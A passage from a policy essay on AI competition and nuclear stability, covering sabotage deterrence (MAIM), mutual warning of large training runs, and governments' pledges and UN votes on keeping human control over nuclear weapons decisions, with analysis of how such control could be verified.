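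If leaders do believe that AI could bring total domination, the saboteur has reason to act before the project succeeds, and the developer has reason to finish before an attack. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers describes a further step, in which a state that expects to be sabotaged attacks first.

The target's nuclear weapons may be the largest obstacle to such threats. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then choose to risk American superintelligence rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that vague red lines work, but if it deters cyberattacks, it should also deter those on American data centres.

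Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might stop one project, but AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim could see the attack as the start of a larger one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But this view can prevent escalation only if the target shares it, and India and Pakistan had no such shared view in May 2025.

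Their best defence is that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to use sabotage whether or not anyone published a doctrine, and that agreed limits are better than improvised attacks. This argument is persuasive for hotlines, talks about red lines and remote data centres, but less so for a public promise to attack, which could commit a government to an operation it would otherwise have rejected.

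Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that, if so, its sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. He multiplies these to get about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his own definitions, the first two steps already include that delay, so its chance is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

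### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. They would also protect their AI systems, infrastructure and populations against attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could impose its will on the other.

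Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or limit AI progress.

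Resilience conflicts with some of the measures that MAIM needs. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden parts of the American AI industry, but MAIM relies on rivals being able to see and disable each other's projects. A government that dispersed its data centres purely for protection could still appear to be preparing a secret bid for dominance. Open backup facilities would cause less suspicion than hidden ones but would be easier to attack.

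### Mutual warning

Rivals could agree to warn each other about major AI projects without limiting them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and let the other side monitor it. An undeclared run above that threshold would break the agreement.

AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run office would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access if it found a mismatch. The two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Monitoring has to work during training, because once someone has trained and copied a model, it is too late for a report to act as a warning.

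The bargain appeals to states that fear surprise more than they value secrecy. For example, a government might see a 10% chance of a surprise that would lead to a loss of 50 from emergency measures, making reliable warning worth 5. It should accept monitoring that exposes secrets worth 3 and weakens a temporary lead worth 1, but refuse if it hopes for a permanent lead worth 40. Mutual warning is therefore hardest to agree on in the situation MAIM assumes, where a small lead could become decisive.

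Declaring an important project in advance could also make sabotage easier, because a rival would learn when it will begin. States would probably need to promise not to attack declared runs, and to treat secret ones more severely.

Measuring computation will become less useful over time. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation, developers can split a training run across several companies, and some models improve when they use more computation to answer questions, without a new training run. Daley therefore regards the threshold as a temporary warning sign that negotiators would have to revise.

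Better monitoring can make agreement harder. Data on chip use may reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, and AI helps inspectors work this out. The inspected state then restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Other disagreements also remained, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

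He suggests building channels that reveal whether a run complied and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Joint technical trials could start before formal negotiations and show both sides how much each method detects and how much other information it reveals.

### Cooperation instead of a race

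Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why two states may race even when both would be better off holding back. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 to reflect accidents, misuse and nuclear instability, but racing is still the better choice for each state.

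The choice changes if racing alone becomes less attractive. They think this may be the case, because a decisive advantage could require a lead of many stages of development and rivals might steal the leader's models. If the payoff for racing alone fell from 4 to 2.5, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do best to hold back too. The threat of sabotage could reduce the payoff in the same way, but it would also raise the risk of war. Mutual warning would help each state see whether the other was holding back.

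Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The last two would harm the winner too. They argue that China does not yet appear set on racing, so an American rush could create the competitor the United States fears. They want the United States to improve AI safety alone and with other countries.

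The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, is sceptical of arms control for AI. It argues that China is behind in advanced models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to catch up. It also says AI is a general industrial capability that negotiators cannot count and cap like missiles. Both objections are serious for a joint slowdown, which would need strong verification and limits on China too. They apply less to mutual warning, which lets both countries keep developing AI, and hardly at all to safety work that the United States would want for its own protection.

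## What governments have promised and what can be verified

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, which is a much smaller commitment than limiting their AI research. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. All seven accept that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different steps from warning to launch, and outsiders have few ways to check whether a government keeps them.

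### What each promise covers

The broadest wording comes from an August 2022 paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers the crews who carry out an order. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, highlight another promise in the same paper, to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. A president with ten minutes to answer a missile warning hardly has enough time for this, with or without AI.

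Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised much less in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording would allow an AI system to assess the warning, draw up the options and recommend one, as long as a person then decided. Read literally, it would even let machines carry out the decision without a crew.

In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so a system that launches unless the crew objects would violate the principle. But the principle does not cover the advice a president receives, and the section does not forbid anything. A 2023 bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative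 Ted Lieu would have barred spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

Several governments restated their positions in reports to the 2026 NPT conference. The United States promised to keep a person in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This promise leaves out the 2022 text's words "all actions critical to", so it may be weaker even though it sounds stricter. The 2022 text requires human involvement in each critical action, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The drafters may not have intended any change. France only referred to its 2022 commitment.

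Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top leaders. The statement covers all nuclear weapons activities but is hard to break, because a "decisive role" could mean checking every warning or only approving the design of an automatic system.

In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that human control was an important limit on weapons with AI, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. It objected to "reliability" and "explainability" for the same reason. The objection has some merit, since nobody can show that a state has broken an undefined rule. But negotiators could write definitions, and "human involvement and judgment" is no clearer than the phrases Russia rejects.

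China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". Saalman points out that this returns to wording China used in 2021, which does not single out nuclear weapons. It is also unclear whether warning software would count as a weapons system. The white paper adds that people must take ultimate responsibility, but a government could meet that requirement by blaming an official after a machine had acted alone.

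India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Four months earlier, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear official position from India or Russia. Pakistan told the UN that it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle.

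The table compares what the statements cover when read literally. "Assumed" means the wording takes a human decision for granted without promising one.

| Statement | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Carrying out the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US section 1638 | No | Assumed | Yes |
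| US report, 2026 | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | "Relevant" weapons |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | No | Yes | No |

Even the 2022 text depends on the word "critical", and *Pragmatic Approaches* reports that no state has fully spelled out which actions the word covers. For example, software might discard a sensor reading before an officer sees it, and the text requires a person to take part only if that step counts as critical.

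Governments have discussed human control of conventional autonomous weapons in more detail than human control of nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross defined the critical functions of autonomous weapons as selecting and attacking targets. A 2024 UN report on these discussions listed what operators must be able to do, such as limiting the area and duration of an attack, changing the mission and switching the weapon off. A nuclear equivalent would have to name steps such as rejecting a sensor reading, declaring a warning confirmed and removing an option from the president's list.

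### Directive 3000.09 and suppliers' terms

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person in the loop. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will work as intended under realistic conditions. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden attacks.

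The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the legal review is still required. The waiver could speed up a useful defence in wartime, but it could also remove the senior review in a crisis, when commanders may be most tempted to use a system that nobody has tested properly.

The directive also offers little protection against bad advice, because it covers only weapon systems. Software that assesses a missile warning or recommends a nuclear option would normally fall outside it. The Pentagon can also change the directive without a vote in Congress. Kimball (2026) argues in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that such changeable policies are inadequate, and calls for legislation and international agreements.

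AI companies can set their own limits in contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Neither limit covered using Claude to advise a president on nuclear options.

Contract terms are a weak safeguard for nuclear command. A company usually cannot see how officers use its model on a classified network, and a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can turn to another. It can also run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer's continuing consent. Kimball thinks the heads of AI companies have a moral duty to help, but that nobody should rely on them to do so.

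### Declarations, summits and the Rome appeal

In February 2023 the United States published a draft Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which included the broad nuclear wording of 2022. It removed the nuclear clause before launching the final version in November. According to Su and colleagues, American officials had found in talks with allies that the subject needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the voluntary declaration. Kimball says the effort has stalled under the second Trump administration.

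At the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a document that repeats the 2022 wording of the clause. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. Pakistan has therefore accepted a broader promise than the one in its own statement. China, which attended the summit, did not endorse the document, and neither did India.

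The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, won less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. Kimball adds that the summits cover so many subjects, from AI safety to innovation, that they can do little about nuclear weapons.

The American and Chinese governments have not turned the 2024 statement into rules either. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks between major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle of human control. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September could help them explain an accident, but it does not settle what AI may do in nuclear command. Kimball had urged Trump and Xi to start discussing that question at their September summit.

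Private citizens have asked for more than governments have promised. On 16 July 2026 an assembly of more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The declaration does not bind any government, and a treaty would need a more precise word than "reckless" because every state will consider its own use of AI careful.

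In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Nikita Gryazin writes that a treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time to negotiate. Gryazin suggests that states could meanwhile begin by voluntarily exchanging information about their principles for human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Under the Vienna Document, European states and others already exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance.

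### How states voted at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

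Four states that have promised human control over nuclear weapons voted against a resolution demanding it. The wording suggests possible reasons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems in general, not just of critical actions. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they apply those policies. It also describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on deterrence are unlikely to welcome. A vote against the resolution is therefore not evidence that a state wants AI to make launch decisions.

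The United States has also turned against a more general resolution on military AI. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea opposed it in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the committee approved a new version by 166 votes to 5, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against it. That resolution contains no demand comparable to the nuclear text's on command systems, so the change suggests that the United States more broadly resists discussing military AI at the UN.

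General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they contain the word "demands". The nuclear resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In June of that year, UN members met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. Kimball calls these exchanges inconclusive.

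States without nuclear weapons continue to call on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons did so at a conference on 4 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Why human control is hard to verify

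Nuclear arms control has relied mainly on objects that inspectors can count. A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph it. But a single software setting may be the only difference between a launch system that waits for a person's approval and one that does not. Inspectors would struggle to predict a machine-learning model's behavior from its code, and they could not be sure that the code they were reading was the code in use.

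The Soviet retaliation system Perimeter shows how little outsiders may notice. Its 1984 test did not alert American intelligence, and specialists still disagree about how much freedom its crew had. Inspectors would have to determine how much freedom the crew has in a system that is in use, and its owner might be trying to mislead them.

Even an honest state has reasons to keep its procedures secret. If it shows a rival that its officers never confirm an attack until two particular radar stations have reported, the rival gets good evidence of a human check but also learns which stations to destroy or deceive. A state that already doubts its second-strike capability has the most to lose from sharing this information.

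A state could also switch on an automatic launch mode in minutes, probably during a crisis, when it would be least willing to admit inspectors. By contrast, a state that secretly exceeds a limit on missiles needs months or years to gain much from cheating, so its rivals may have time to respond. If the launch mode were on for two weeks a year and inspectors made four surprise visits on random days, they would have only about a 14% chance of visiting while it was on. Tamper-proof equipment that runs only registered software would reduce the problem, but a nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival put such equipment in its command system.

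### What states could show each other

A demonstration that a state has kept its human checks is stronger evidence if a state that had secretly removed them would find it hard to stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival thinks the two cases equally likely. If 95% of honest states and 90% of cheating states could produce a certain document, seeing it raises the rival's confidence in the checks from 50% to only 51%. If 90% of honest states but only 30% of cheating states could pass a certain test, seeing a state pass raises that confidence to 75%. Many official statements may therefore prove less than one test that is hard to fake.

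Governments can easily publish their procedures for nuclear decisions. India has disclosed that only a political council, advised by an executive council, can authorise nuclear use. The United States has said that the defence secretary approves nuclear plans. Such documents show only what officers are supposed to do. Rivals can still compare them with their own intelligence, and the documents would be more useful if they named the points at which an officer may reject an AI assessment.

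Staffing is harder to fake over many years, because it involves training courses, housing and people who may talk. If a government quietly cut its warning crews, foreign intelligence might notice. A full roster would show that people are available to make the decision, but not that the system needs their approval to act. The crew might only supervise a system that acts unless they intervene, or they might approve everything the software recommends.

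A state could invite observers to watch a crew deal with a false AI warning on a simulator disconnected from the live system. The crew would know it was being watched, and the state could rehearse the answer, so the observers should choose the scenarios. Suppose the two sides agree on 20 possible scenarios and the observers pick three on the day. If the state had prepared its crew for only ten, there would be about an 11% chance that it had prepared for all three. Success would be fairly good evidence that the crew can reject a machine's advice, although the real system might not give the crew the same chance to do so.

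If a state published results from its fail-safe reviews, rivals could see whether it looks for its own mistakes. The state could report who carried out the review, how many serious faults they found and how many the armed forces had fixed, without describing the faults. A review that reported some faults would be more believable than one that reported none. Rivals would still have to trust the reviewers, unless independent auditors, whom Kimball recommends, could see the evidence.

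If a state explains that it tests its warning software against corrupted data and failed sensors, other states learn which dangers it takes seriously, but not whether the software passed. Sharing test methods is still useful when both sides want to avoid accidents, because one may learn of a test it had overlooked.

Physical separation might give the strongest evidence. Kimball wants AI used for early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. Inspectors could in principle check that no cable or radio link joins the two systems, and rebuilding a link would take longer than changing a software setting. But they would need access to very sensitive sites, and might miss a hidden connection. Separation also wouldn't prevent automation bias, since a person could still trust the AI's mistaken conclusion and pass it on to those with launch authority.

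The nuclear-armed states would need somewhere to exchange this information. Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts from many countries. In the European Leadership Network commentary, Gryazin proposes that states begin with national fail-safe reviews and bilateral crisis protocols. Gryazin also names an existing forum, the regular meeting of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. A small group might share more, but this one leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

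### Whether the pledges cost anything

A promise not to hand over the launch decision changes nothing if leaders would never hand it over anyway. There is good reason to think they wouldn't. Soviet leaders kept control of Perimeter's activation, and Horowitz expects most leaders to want the same control. The United States, Britain and France described their 2022 text as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were not claiming to give anything up.

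The argument is persuasive for the Biden–Xi statement but weaker for promises about warning and advice, where armed forces want to use AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. The command also does non-nuclear work, and Correll did not say that AI was informing launch decisions. But a strict reading of "informing" could limit the command's future use of AI.

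Governments have also acted as though the wording matters. The United States dropped the nuclear clause from its 2023 declaration after consulting allies, and China declined to endorse the broad sentence in Seoul but later accepted a narrow one with Biden. They might have had other reasons, such as disliking the forum or someone else's text. Still, the promises should have been easier to sign if they placed no constraint on governments.

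Even a promise that is easy to make can have some value. Officials can cite it when they object to a new weapon, and a leader who breaks it may suffer politically. But this only helps if somebody finds out, and the states most tempted to automate may not have promised anything. North Korea, for example, has made no known pledge and voted against the UN resolution.

Governments could make their promises more binding, and so more informative, by publishing a list of the actions they consider critical. For example, the United States could state that no AI system may declare an attack confirmed or withhold an independent sensor's readings from the officers on duty, without revealing where its sensors are or how its software works. Rivals still could not verify every item, but American officers, members of Congress and auditors would have a definite rule for judging the next system the Pentagon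 wants to buy.
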